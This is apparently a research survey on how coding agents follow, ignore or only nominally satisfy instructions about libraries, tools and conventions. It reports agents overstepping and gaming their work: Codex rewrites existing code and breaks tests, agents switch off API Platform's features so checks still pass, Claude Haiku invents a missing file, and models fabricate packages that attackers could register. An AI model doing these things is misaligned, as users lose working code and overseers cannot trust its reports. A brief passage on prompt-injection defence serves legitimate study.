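Omissions made up 77.1% of all failures, mainly because the benchmark has over three times as many verdicts on rules that require something as on rules that forbid something. Agents were only slightly more likely to break the first kind of rule.

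This gives little support to Tang's suggestion that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", but it doesn't refute it, because the two groups contain different rules. The published failure rates also combine rules that oppose the model's default with rules that don't. A better test would compare "use a socket" with "do not use urllib" on the same task.

The large number of omissions matters more to someone checking an agent's work than the small difference in failure rates, because a search for forbidden libraries would not find a required step that the agent skipped.

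### Rules that hold every time and rules that never do

In Tang's study, models almost always followed most of the constraints that opposed their defaults, but almost always broke a few. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, found a similar split in real projects. They took instructions from project instruction files and wrote a small program to check each one against the code that agents later committed to the project's history.

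Agents followed 54.4% of the 2,053 checkable instructions in every relevant commit, 37.3% in none, and 8.3% in some. Part of this split is inevitable, because 540 instructions had only one relevant commit and could score only 0% or 100%. But among instructions with at least five relevant commits, 86.2% still fell at one extreme or the other.

The checks may have caused some of the split. Voria and colleagues reviewed 94 of the checking programs and found that 27 implemented the instruction incorrectly. A common error was to treat an example as a requirement. For instance, if a rule said to name files "like user_service.py", a faulty check might fail every commit that lacked that exact file.

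The checks also covered whole files rather than only the agent's changes, so an agent could be credited or blamed for code that was already there. The study has no comparison without the instructions, so some of the 54.4% may be coincidence.

A similar split appears inside a model in *Semantic Gravity Wells*. The study gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with one-word answers and measured how much banning a word lowered its probability. When the word's probability without the ban was at least 80%, the ban lowered it by an average of 90 percentage points in cases where the model then avoided the word, but by only 19 points where the model still used it. Some difference is unavoidable, because the model is more likely to use a word whose probability stays high. Still, the ban often seems to have worked either almost completely or hardly at all, which an average over all the questions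 would hide.

Naming the forbidden word made it more likely in 27% of the failures and 13% of the successes, most often in failures where the word had been unlikely to begin with. Similarly, "do not use urllib" might occasionally lead a model to use urllib when it otherwise would not have. The study tested only single words in one small model, so it is unknown whether this happens with programming methods.

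### When a written rule reliably overrides the default

A model can follow an instruction even when it opposes a strong default. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Precedent or Intent?* by asking coding agents to add a feature to a small web program. The feature could take either of two forms, both of which passed the tests. For example, the program could return a task's identifier as a number (1) or as text ("1").

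They first measured the defaults by removing all existing code that an agent might copy. Across six such choices, four agents picked the same option in 359 of 360 runs. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol.

The researchers then restored the existing code and tested whether an instruction could make two of the agents depart from it. In the identifier example, both the default and all the existing code used numbers, and the instruction required text:

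| Guidance | Runs that used the required form and passed the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 60 |
| A code example | 38 of 60 |
| A written rule | 59 of 60 |
| A written rule and a code example | 60 of 60 |

The written rule therefore increased use of the required form by about 98 percentage points. If the agents would otherwise have chosen that form once in 360 runs, this is a shift of about 10 in log-odds, compared with 1.1 for the named algorithms in *DivAlgo*. In a similar test in four open-source projects, a rule requiring the program to wrap its reply in an extra layer of data raised the number of successful runs from 0 to 117 out of 120.

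These results are evidence against the idea that instructions are hard to follow simply because they oppose a model's default. But the tasks were much easier to comply with than those in *Harness-IF*. Each had one rule about a small, clearly located piece of code, while the *Harness-IF* agents had to apply 25 to 35 rules over several turns. Changing how a program returns an identifier also takes much less work than changing its algorithm.

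The written rule also included a statement that the instruction "takes precedence over" the existing code, which Tang's constraints may not have included. A code example without this statement was much less reliable, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the example in all 15 runs of the identifier task. But Zhu and colleagues did not test the written rule without the statement, so the improvement could have come from the statement or from putting the requirement into words.

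## Required libraries the model knows poorly or in an old version

The agents in Zhu and colleagues' tests already knew how to write the form the rule required. But a prompt can name a function or library that the model has never seen, or knows only in an older version. If the model then uses something else, the cause may be missing knowledge rather than habit, and a firmer instruction may not help.

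Libraries keep changing after a model's training ends. PyTorch, a machine learning library, once had a function called torch.gels. Its developers deprecated torch.gels in 2019 in favor of torch.lstsq, then deprecated torch.lstsq in 2021 in favor of torch.linalg.lstsq. Public code contains all three names, so a model trained on it learns all three.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *How and Why LLMs Use Deprecated APIs in Code Completion?*, tested seven models on 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements. They found 28,125 pieces of public code that called one or the other, cut each off just before the call, and had the models continue it. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting rate of deprecated use as 25–38%. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama-7B, are long out of date. The prompts didn't say which function to use, so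 the rate only describes what the models did by default.

Wang and colleagues also tried two corrections. In the first, software replaced the old function's name with the new one and let the model write the rest of the call, which fixed more than 85% of the open models' deprecated calls. The second, adding an instruction to use the replacement, worked less well.

Researchers call it a context-memory conflict when a prompt describes a library differently from how the model learned it. The model can then write the old code anyway or use the new function incorrectly.

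### Adopting an update and getting it to run

Ashik and colleagues measured these two failures separately. From the release notes of eight Python libraries, they collected 270 changes in versions released after December 2023:

- 45 deprecated functions with a recommended replacement
- 128 modified functions, with a new name, different parameters or a different type of result
- 97 added functions

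They chose 11 models whose training data ended before then. Each prompt described one change and asked for a short program that used the updated function. A second version of the prompt added the function's official documentation, including its parameters and usage notes.

The adoption rate is the share of programs that use the update at all, even incorrectly. GPT-5 mini labeled the programs for adoption, and its labels matched those of two researchers on 91.4% of 1,000 programs. The executable rate is the share of adopting programs that run without an error in the version that introduced the change. It excludes programs that didn't adopt the update because they might run using another function, and a silent substitution would then count as a success.

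These are the results for each model, averaged over the three types of change:

| Model | Adopts: description only | Adopts: with documentation | Runs: description only | Runs: with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9% | 98.6% | 61.8% | 76.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 72.7% | 89.5% | 40.8% | 72.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 68.0% | 90.9% | 46.0% | 79.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 74.5% | 94.8% | 56.3% | 75.4% |
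| CodeLlama 7B | 63.5% | 91.9% | 26.7% | 67.2% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 65.9% | 94.0% | 35.2% | 50.1% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 90.4% | 96.3% | 44.2% | 67.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 1.5B | 59.9% | 81.6% | 23.9% | 49.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 75.1% | 95.1% | 37.2% | 64.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 14B | 81.2% | 95.3% | 45.2% | 60.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 32B | 83.7% | 93.7% | 50.7% | 66.2% |

Documentation raised both rates for every model. Larger models usually adopted more of the updates, but their programs weren't consistently more likely to run.

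The type of change also mattered:

| Type of change | Adopts: description only | Adopts: with documentation | Runs: description only | Runs: with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated | 59.2% | 94.8% | 45.7% | 77.2% |
| Modified | 76.9% | 87.1% | 44.4% | 58.2% |
| Added | 88.0% | 96.7% | 37.5% | 63.7% |

When the prompt included only a description, models adopted newly added functions most often, but the resulting programs were the least likely to run, possibly because the model can copy a new function's name from the prompt but has to guess its parameters. Deprecated functions had the lowest adoption rate, probably because the model had already learned an old function for the job. Once the prompt included documentation, modified functions had the lowest adoption rate and their programs were the least likely to run. Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar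 function conflicts most with what the model has learned.

Documentation didn't always help. For modified functions, it reduced the number of working programs from 94 to 87 for GPT-4o mini and from 44 to 17 for CodeLlama 13B.

### Ignoring an instruction and failing to carry it out

These counts of GPT-4o mini's results for all 270 changes show the gap between the two measures more clearly. In the last column, the prompt also told the model to reason step by step and then check its own code against the documentation.

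| Result | Description only | With documentation | With documentation, reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't adopt the update | 34 | 5 | 3 |
| Adopted it, but the program failed | 83 | 70 | 52 |
| Adopted it, and the program ran | 153 | 195 | 215 |

Documentation nearly eliminated the cases in which GPT-4o mini ignored the update, but only slightly reduced the number of failed attempts to use it. Of the 270 programs, 75 didn't work, but at most five of those failures came from not following the instruction, so a more forceful instruction would probably help little.

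The other models showed a similar pattern. With documentation, reasoning and the self-check, the 11 models produced 976 failures, and 781 of them (80%) came after the model had adopted the update. Reasoning and the self-check raised the average executable rate from 66.4% to 73.9%, but raised the adoption rate by only about two points.

The line between ignoring an update and failing to use it correctly isn't exact. GPT-5 mini attributed 47.9% of the 781 failed programs to errors unrelated to the update, such as faulty syntax. That still leaves about 407 that failed to use the update correctly, roughly twice the 195 that didn't adopt it. Some of those 195 also reflect missing knowledge. When models failed to adopt an added function, 63% of the programs called an invented function instead.

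Adoption is also a lenient standard. A program that calls the right function with some outdated parameters can count as adopting the change. The study also didn't test the output, so a program that runs may still give the wrong answer.

One of GPT-4o mini's failures is a case of nominal use. The prompt asked for numpy.unique_values, a function added in NumPy 2.0.0, and included its documentation. The model's program, shortened here, used the older numpy.unique instead:

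```python
import numpy as np

array = np.array([1, 2, 2, 3])
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

The required name appears only as a variable, so the program would pass a text search for "unique_values". It also runs and returns the right values.

### Stating the library version

Ashik and colleagues had to use older models so that the changes would be new to the models. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on functions from 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In one test, the model had to fill in a function call that had been removed from real code written for a particular version.

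Describing the missing function without naming it raised accuracy by 10–20 percentage points. Stating the required version had no clear effect. For PyTorch functions that had changed between versions, GPT-5.5's accuracy went from 89.0% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 77.2% to 77.1%. Both changes were within the margin of error.

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the models are largely "version-oblivious", but this test is weak evidence for that because the models may have made few errors that stating the version could correct. With the version stated, GPT-5.5 chose a function from the wrong version in at most about 1% of answers. Most of its errors were wrong functions from the right version or functions that never existed.

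In a second test, which gives better evidence, the prompt named a function and a version, and the model had to list the function's parameters from memory. For functions whose parameters had changed, 4.0–6.3% of the parameters GPT-5.5 listed belonged to a different version, depending on the library. When it wrote a call inside real code, the figure was only 1.5–2.2%, perhaps because it could leave out parameters it was unsure of.

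The models in the main tests had no tools and didn't reason before answering. Three of them scored higher when they repeated the PyTorch tests with reasoning, but they still did worse on changed functions than on stable ones. An agent could look up the installed version, but Cipollone and colleagues argue that it will do so only if it recognizes a gap in its knowledge. If a familiar function still works in the required version, no error will prompt the agent to search.

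### When the prompt names an obsolete library

In the cases so far, the right response was to use the function named in the prompt. Lin, Liu and Bao, in *Can LLMs Keep Up with Library Changes?*, studied cases where this may be wrong. They took 667 Stack Overflow questions whose accepted answers used one of 20 libraries they considered obsolete. Five models answered each question three times. The prompt asked for a function that was "secure, popular, and up-to-date".

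In 243 of the questions, the user named the old library. The other 424 described only what the code should do. The table gives the share of answers that used the old library, out of those that used either the old one or a recognized replacement:

| Model | Old library not named | Old library named |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 17.7% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.3% | 43.9% |
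| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-4o | 14.7% | 34.1% |

An ordinary compliance rate would count the answers that used the named library as successes. Here, they conflict with the request for up-to-date code.

The difference of 19 to 34 percentage points between the columns isn't purely the effect of the name, because the two groups contain different questions. Someone who asks how to do something in Twisted, a networking library, may have a whole program built on it. An answer that uses asyncio, the study's replacement for it, would then be of little use. Some of the 20 libraries are also obsolete only in a loose sense. Pickle and urllib, for example, are still part of Python's standard library.

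The models could evidently use many of the replacements without being given their names. Telling them that a library was deprecated reduced GPT-4o's overall use of old libraries from 22.2% to 2.1%, and Qwen-Plus's from 31.3% to 10.0%. Also naming the recommended replacements reduced Qwen-Plus's rate to 2.8% but made little further difference to GPT-4o's. For pytz, a time zone library, telling GPT-4o about the deprecation raised its use of a replacement from 3% to 100%.

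A user who knows that a library is obsolete can therefore fix the problem with a few words, but would also be less likely to ask for that library.

### Misspelt and non-existent libraries

If the required library doesn't exist, the model can correct the user, substitute a real library or invent the missing one. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 270 requests, most of them impossible to satisfy. Some named packages (installable libraries) or other components that don't exist, while others asked for impossible algorithms or misspelt the name of a real package. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the answers and agreed with human labels 94% of the time.

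The models usually corrected misspellings but accepted made-up names that looked plausible:

| What the prompt named | Answers that treated it as real |
|---|---|
| Made-up JavaScript package | 94% |
| Made-up Rust package | 87% |
| Made-up C header file | 76% |
| Made-up Go module | 63% |
| Made-up Python package | 63% |
| Made-up Java component | 33% |
| Misspelt name of a real package | 14% |

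One prompt was a request for dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 replied with an installation command, a list of options and a security tip, and 15 of the other 16 models also treated the package as real.

The request itself causes most of these inventions. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five recent models ordinary programming questions and found that 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned didn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2, which was in both studies, mentioned an invented package in 0.81% of its answers to Churilov's JavaScript questions, but went along with all 12 made-up JavaScript packages that Dasu and colleagues requested. The two studies used different tasks, but that can hardly explain a gap of 99 percentage points.

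Larger models were only somewhat better. When asked to use made-up JavaScript and Rust packages, the four smallest models complied every time, and the five largest complied 85% of the time. MiniMax-M3 complied least often, but still did so half the time. These results may not apply to the best closed models, which the study didn't include.

The wording of the request may also matter. Across all types of request, models gave answers with no basis in fact 64% of the time when the prompt presented the task as an example for internal documentation, and 43% of the time when the user said they were learning the language. But each request appeared with only one wording, so differences between the requests could explain part of the gap.

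Of all the answers with no basis in fact, including those to impossible algorithms, about 66% gave no warning. Another 19% warned that the request might be impossible but wrote the code anyway, and 13% solved a different problem or dropped a requirement without saying so. These shares are rough, because the judge and the human labels agreed on the type of answer only 67% of the time. They also leave out the most useful substitutions, in which the model said that a package didn't exist and used a real one instead, because Dasu and colleagues counted those answers as refusals.

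When models went along with a made-up component, 18% of their answers resembled the lookalike from the heapq example. They contained only real, usable code, with the made-up name attached in a comment, a function name or the explanation. A check that every import exists would accept these answers, while a syntax-tree check for the requested package would accept a program that imports and calls a package that doesn't exist.

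Inventing a package can be worse than using the wrong one, because an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name and wait for someone to run the model's installation command. Churilov found at least 23 suggested names that had previously hosted malware, which has since been removed from the registries.

A prompt can also encourage a model to invent a package without naming one, such as by asking for "the newest and most capable library" for a task. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) included such requests in a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. After a retry, the paper's detector still found suspect packages in 0–10% of routine tasks and 40–73% of prompts designed to elicit invented packages. The model refused six of ten separate requests that directly named a made-up package.

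The detector probably overstates the problem. It flagged 179 package names, of which 90 exist on PyPI, Python's package registry. Raj and Sahu treat these 90 as suspicious lookalikes of well-known packages, but at least 54 are correct import names, such as PIL for Pillow and skimage for scikit-image. Churilov had made a similar mistake in earlier versions of the other study, and removed 26 names from a list of supposedly invented ones because they came from correct import statements.

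## Coding agents that are told to use one tool and use another

A coding agent can often do the same job with any one of several tools. CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software automatically, gives an agent three ways to find out why a build failed. The agent can run CircleCI's command-line program, send requests to its web API (an interface for other programs), or use its MCP server.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way for a service to publish a list of operations that a model can call, with the name, description and parameters of each. For command-line programs, the model usually gets only a general tool for running commands and has to know what to type. According to *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026), the knowledge needed to use an MCP operation is in the request, while for a command-line program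 it is mostly in what the model learned during training. Many agents can use both; eight of the 11 systems in *Harness Engineering* (2026) support MCP.

### Told to use the command line

CircleCI added a button that copies a prompt for diagnosing a failed build. The prompt tells the agent to run a new command in the command-line program, but more customers clicked the button than ran the command. Sandoval (2026) investigated why in *When MCP is present, it always wins*.

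Sandoval gave Claude Sonnet 5 the address of a failed build and asked it to diagnose the error without fixing it. The ten conditions, with 27 samples each, varied which of three tools were available (a command-line program, an MCP server and a web API) and whether the prompt left the choice open or told the agent to use the command-line program. When the MCP server was available, the agent almost always used it, even when told to use the command line. Without the MCP server, it preferred the web API.

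Sandoval then repeated the free-choice runs and asked the agent to justify its choice. The agent said that the API returned structured data and needed no interactive login, and that MCP gave structured access without handwritten API calls. Neither was a valid reason to avoid the command-line program, which was already logged in, could return structured data, and didn't require handwritten API calls either.

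Sandoval therefore added to the prompt that the program was logged in and had an option for structured output, and listed the exact commands to type. The share of sessions that used the command line rose from 0% to 100%, although some also used the API. These figures seem to describe sessions without the MCP server, because the agent still preferred MCP wherever it was available.

A model's explanation of its own choice, such as the one Wilson got from Claude Sonnet 4.5, is weak evidence about the cause. Sandoval's test is better evidence, because the agent's behavior changed after Sandoval corrected the supposed misunderstanding. But the example commands alone might have changed the behavior, since they saved the agent from working out what to type. Adding the three pieces of information separately would show which one mattered.

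The experiment is also small, covering one model, one task and one company's tools, which Sandoval works on. Even if all 27 sessions in a condition used the command line, the true rate could be as low as about 90%. A change from 0% to 100% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the result may not hold for other tools.

### MCP does not always win

Alier Forment and colleagues found a different pattern with GitHub. They connected GitHub's MCP server in 21 runs and recorded which tools the agents called:

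| What the agent used | Runs |
|---|---|
| Only MCP tools | 6 |
| Only shell commands | 6 |
| Both | 6 |
| No tools | 3 |
| Direct web requests that bypassed both | 4 |

(The rows add up to 25, so some runs must appear twice.)

Adding an instruction to use the available interface made little difference, as in Sandoval's experiment, although the agent there ignored the command line and many of these agents ignored MCP.

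Sandoval argues that MCP has a built-in advantage because its tool definitions are already in the model's context. That can't be the whole explanation, since GitHub's definitions were there too. Another possibility is that agents use whichever tool they best know how to operate. GitHub's command-line programs appear throughout public code and tutorials, so a model needs little help with them, whereas the CircleCI command was new. This explanation would fit both results, but neither experiment tested it.

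Removing the alternative tool was a more effective way to get agents to use the intended one than telling them to use it. In their main experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues gave some agents no MCP server, and all 25 runs with recorded tool calls in this group used only the command line. They gave other agents the MCP server and a shell without GitHub credentials. Of the 17 recorded runs in that group, 11 used only MCP tools and two used no MCP tools.

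Often, though, agents do use a tool when their instructions name it. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) ran four agents on real programming tasks with and without instruction files. Agents used uv, a package manager for Python, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. For tools specific to one project, the averages were 2.5 and under 0.05.

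A project whose file mentions uv is probably set up for uv, which explains some of this difference even without the instruction. The averages also don't measure how often agents complied, since a few tasks with many calls could produce the same numbers. But adding instruction files to the same tasks also increased use of such tools, so the files seem to have had an effect.

### A framework that the agent switched off

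An agent can also install the required tool and then bypass it. Bluchet (2026), in *Coding agents skip API Platform unless AGENTS.md says what to build*, tested this with API Platform, a framework for building web APIs that Bluchet maintains. The framework can read requests, check the data and format the replies, so programmers write little code for each address. It runs on Symfony, a general web framework where programmers often handle requests in functions called controllers.

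Bluchet asked Claude Haiku to build an API for a bookshop on API Platform. Most of the resulting programs declared their data to API Platform as expected, but sent every request to handwritten Symfony controllers and turned off the framework's reading, checking, saving and formatting. The agents had found the settings for this by searching the framework's source code. The programs passed their tests, which called the API from outside and did not examine the code.

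This is nominal use across a whole program. A check for the import would pass, and so might a check that the program used API Platform's declarations, even though the framework only passed each request to the right controller. The agents had a reason to do this in the first task, which specified a reply format different from API Platform's default.

Bluchet then wrote a task that suited the framework better, using a reply format that it supports directly. Most agents still wrote controllers when they had no further instructions. Bluchet compared four conditions, with three runs of each:

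- No added instructions.
- The project's official AGENTS.md, which points to the documentation. Two of the three agents still wrote controllers.
- The same file plus 15 skills, which are sets of instructions that an agent can load when it needs them. The agents did better, but never loaded a skill.
- A new AGENTS.md that begins "Build every endpoint with API Platform, not with Symfony controllers".

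The new file also explained what a handwritten controller would lose and gave a recipe for each common way of extending the framework. Bluchet reports a clear improvement over the official file. But each condition had only three runs, and even three successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Bluchet also wrote the file knowing what the task required, so it may work less well on other tasks.

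The test scores gave the agents no reason to use API Platform as instructed. In earlier runs on an unpatched version, programs that used it properly passed 270 to 278 of the 281 checks, while those that bypassed it passed all 281. Most of the failures came from bugs in API Platform itself.

### Requirement, ban and reason

Bluchet's opening line combines a requirement, a ban and a reason, so the test can't show which of them helped. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, compared such wordings separately. They added one rule to the end of the instruction files for 86 programming tasks. It required the comment "# @tracked" under the first line of every Python function that the agent added or changed. Each agent attempted every task three times with each of four wordings:

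- **Direct:** add the comment to every such function.
- **Explained:** add it, because an audit system uses it to find functions that agents have touched.
- **Conditional:** if you add or change a function, add the comment.
- **Prohibitive:** never add or change a function without the comment.

The table shows the share of sessions in which every relevant function had the comment:

| Agent and model | Direct | Explained | Conditional | Prohibitive |
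|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| qwen-code, gpt-oss-120b | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| qwen-code, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

Tang's study left open whether giving a reason would help. Here, a reason made no difference for Opus 5, lowered compliance for Sonnet 5 and raised it for gpt-oss-120b. The conditional wording did worse than the direct one in every row, though the difference in the last row is too small to be meaningful.

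The experiment also compares a requirement and a ban with the same content, which the evidence from Tang and *Harness-IF* doesn't allow. For Sonnet 5, the ban did 54 percentage points worse. But "never change a function without the comment" is awkward because its two negatives amount to a requirement, and a plain ban such as "do not use urllib" might do better. Tsuchida and colleagues tested only one sentence of each kind, so some of the differences may come from the particular wording.

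### Which source of instructions wins

An agent gets instructions from its developer's system prompt, the project's instruction file, and the user's request. Tool and skill descriptions can also contain rules, and these sources may contradict one another.

Some agents are given written rules for handling conflicting instructions. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces a system prompt that gives an AGENTS.md file in a subfolder precedence over one in an outer folder, and gives direct instructions from the system, developer or user precedence over both.

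Huang and colleagues ran a pilot experiment for *Harness-IF*, separate from the one in which they measured against-prior accuracy, to test which source a model follows when instructions conflict. They wrote four pairs of contradictory style rules and put the two rules of each pair in different places, such as the system prompt and a tool description. They swapped the positions in other runs so that a rule that was easier to follow wouldn't favor one source. In 889 of the 916 runs, which covered nine models, the model clearly followed one rule over the other.

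The system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's request tied for first place, with an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions followed at 3.78, and skill descriptions ranked lowest at 4.56. If the model always followed the latest instruction, the user's request would have ranked first alone, because it comes last in the text the model reads.

Huang and colleagues also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source a strength *s* and estimates how often one source beats another:

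chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(*s* of B − *s* of A))

The strengths were 0.65 for the project file, 0.60 for the user's request, 0.57 for the system prompt, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions. They imply these results:

| Conflict | Estimated result |
|---|---|
| User's request against project file | User's request wins 49% |
| User's request against tool description | User's request wins 76% |
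| User's request against skill description | User's request wins 87% |
| Tool description against skill description | Tool description wins 68% |

The models therefore still followed the weaker sources in a fair number of conflicts. Only six of the nine models individually showed the order found for the group. All nine are older models, and the experiment covered only four conflicts about style.

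The user's request and the project file tied, although the written rule above puts the user first. Claude Code and Codex both deliver the project file inside a user message, so the model may treat the file and the request as coming from the same person, which could explain the tie.

In Sandoval's result, the user asked for the command line, but the agent used a tool it knew from an MCP description. This doesn't contradict the pilot, though it may seem to, because the MCP server only added an option. It didn't order the agent to use the tool or forbid the command line. The user's request was therefore the only instruction, and a ranking of instruction sources can't explain why the agent didn't follow it.

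### Following instructions that are out of date

Agents can also follow an instruction when they probably shouldn't. Instruction files go out of date as a project changes. For example, after the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of the React library, a skill file for agents still listed version 18 for 13 days.

For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code used another. In one, the instruction file required print() for status messages while the code used Python's logging module. Other projects reversed the two, so an agent's general preference for either couldn't explain the results. The user's prompt asked only for a new feature and did not mention conventions.

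They ran each project twice with Claude Code (using Claude Sonnet 5.5) and twice with Codex (using GPT-6 Sol). They then repeated all the runs with a sentence added to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. The sentence told the agent to follow the existing code when it conflicted with the documentation, and to report each inconsistency. This made 320 runs.

In the 160 runs without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With the sentence, 91.4% followed the code. The table gives the results for each agent, which had 80 runs in each condition:

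| Result | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex, without | Codex, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed the tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

Without the sentence, Claude Code nearly always pointed out the conflict but usually followed the file. Codex rarely mentioned the conflict. In a quarter of its runs (20), Codex rewrote existing code to match the file, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of them. In one case, it replaced a set of named values with plain text, as the file required, so the tests could no longer import the original set.

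Xu and Wu attribute the agents' choices to the fact that the instruction file reaches the model as an instruction, while the code reaches it as output from a file-reading tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that text in a web page or a file can't take control of an agent. Claude Code also introduces its instruction files with a statement that the model must follow them exactly. Codex has no such introduction and followed the file even more often, so the statement can't be the main cause.

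The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how the file or the code reached the model. The agents may have taken a direct request as better evidence of what the user wanted than old code. Putting the same rule in a file that the agent opens with a tool would help distinguish these explanations.

Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, had earlier found the same preference for written rules. In all 39 of their trials, agents followed a written standard over code that contradicted it, even when the standard required worse code, such as storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors.

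Mohammadi and colleagues then measured how often agents used the better form in three situations:

| What the agent had | Choices that used the better form |
|---|---|
| A standard that agreed with the code | 100% |
| The code alone | 33% |
| A standard that required the worse form | 0% |

They conclude that deleting an outdated file is better than leaving it. That seems right, but the middle row shows that good existing code does little to guide the agent when nothing tells it to follow that code. Xu and Wu's sentence may therefore work better than deleting the file, though the two studies used different tasks.

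### When the code is the outdated part

A general rule to follow the code would fail when the instruction is right and the code is outdated. Xu and Wu designed all their projects to have an outdated instruction file, but real projects have both kinds of conflict.

Ghimire and Damian found rules that the code already broke on the day developers wrote them. Some of these rules describe changes that developers are still making. One team told agents not to import MUI, a library of interface components, because the team was removing it. The code had 132 such imports when the developers wrote the rule and 74 at the end of the study. An agent told to follow the existing code could reasonably have added more MUI imports.

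An outdated rule and a rule that states a goal can look identical from inside the project, because the code doesn't follow the instruction file in either case. Version history could help tell them apart, since a rule that is newer than the code is more likely to be a goal than a leftover. For 26 of the 33 broken rules, all the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. Ghimire and Damian suggest a simpler remedy, which is for the file to state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

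### When an agent should depart from an instruction

An agent has a good reason to use another method when the required one doesn't work, when two instructions conflict, or when following an instruction would damage something the user evidently wants to keep. The Codex runs that broke a project's tests belong in the last group. Sandoval's agent had a weaker reason. It avoided the command line because of an assumption it could have checked by running one command.

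Even a sensible substitution can hide a problem if the agent doesn't report it. During their GitHub experiment, Alier Forment and colleagues entered a password setting incorrectly, so the MCP server's requests all failed. The run looked like an ordinary partial failure, and only the agent's closing message identified the faulty setting. If the agent had been able to switch to the command line without mentioning it, the task might have succeeded with the setting still wrong.

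The same effect appeared with API Platform. The agents that bypassed the framework passed every check, while those that used it lost points and led Bluchet to report six bugs. A user who only wanted a working bookshop might have preferred the handwritten controllers, but the framework's maintainer learned more from the programs that failed.

Agents differ greatly in how readily they report a problem. Mohammadi and colleagues removed facts that agents needed for a task and recorded whether the agents said they were blocked. Claude Opus said so in all eight runs, Claude Sonnet in two, and GPT-5 in none. Claude Haiku said so once, and in three runs it invented the missing file.

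Claude Code's warnings about outdated files were useful, but they came after the work was done, so the user still had to change the new code. It would be better for an agent to ask before making a large or hard-to-reverse change, such as the Codex rewrites, which removed a median of 198 lines. An agent running unattended, as in Xu and Wu's study, can't ask, so it would be safer for it to leave the existing code alone and report the conflict.

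Agents should also report a change of tool because the finished work may not reveal it. Voria and colleagues note that an instruction to run a linter, a program that checks code for common mistakes, is clear, but following it leaves no trace in the finished files.

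## Required techniques in mathematics and reasoning

A prompt can also tell a model to prove a statement by induction, or to solve a geometry problem without coordinates. Models can depart from these instructions in the same ways they do when writing code.

Suppose a prompt asks for a proof by induction that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. Induction means proving the formula for n = 1, then showing that if it holds for one number, it also holds for the next. A model could instead write the numbers in a row, then again in reverse underneath, and point out that each of the n columns adds up to n + 1. This proof is correct but uses another method. The model could also put the same argument under the headings "base case" and "inductive step" without ever using the formula for the previous number. That would be nominal use, like calling heapq.nlargest and discarding the result.

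### The ProofRank test

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, measured how well models follow such instructions. Their benchmark, ProofRank, has 382 competition problems at high-school level, each with a known final answer. One of its five measures, called adaptivity, works as follows:

1. The researchers collected human solutions from a public forum and from official competition sources.
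2. A language model summarized the solutions to each problem and grouped those that used the same technique.
3. The researchers kept up to four techniques per problem, leaving out any that the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B had used in its own first attempt.
4. Each model received a problem and one technique, with a warning that it would get no credit for a proof that didn't use it.
5. An attempt succeeded only if the final answer was right, the proof was complete, and an LLM judge (also GPT-OSS-120B) found that the technique was central to the proof.

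This produced 445 techniques for 237 problems. Since the techniques come from human solutions, it should nearly always be possible to solve the problem as instructed, unlike with some of NeoCoder's accumulated bans. The third step tilts the test towards instructions that go against GPT-OSS-120B's defaults. Other models may have different defaults, so the results don't show how the instruction affects them.

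### One problem solved in two ways

One ProofRank problem concerns a triangle XYZ in which XY = YZ and the angle at Y is 20°. The point P lies on XZ, twice as far from Z as from X, and Q is the foot of the perpendicular from Z to YP. The task is to find the angle XQY.

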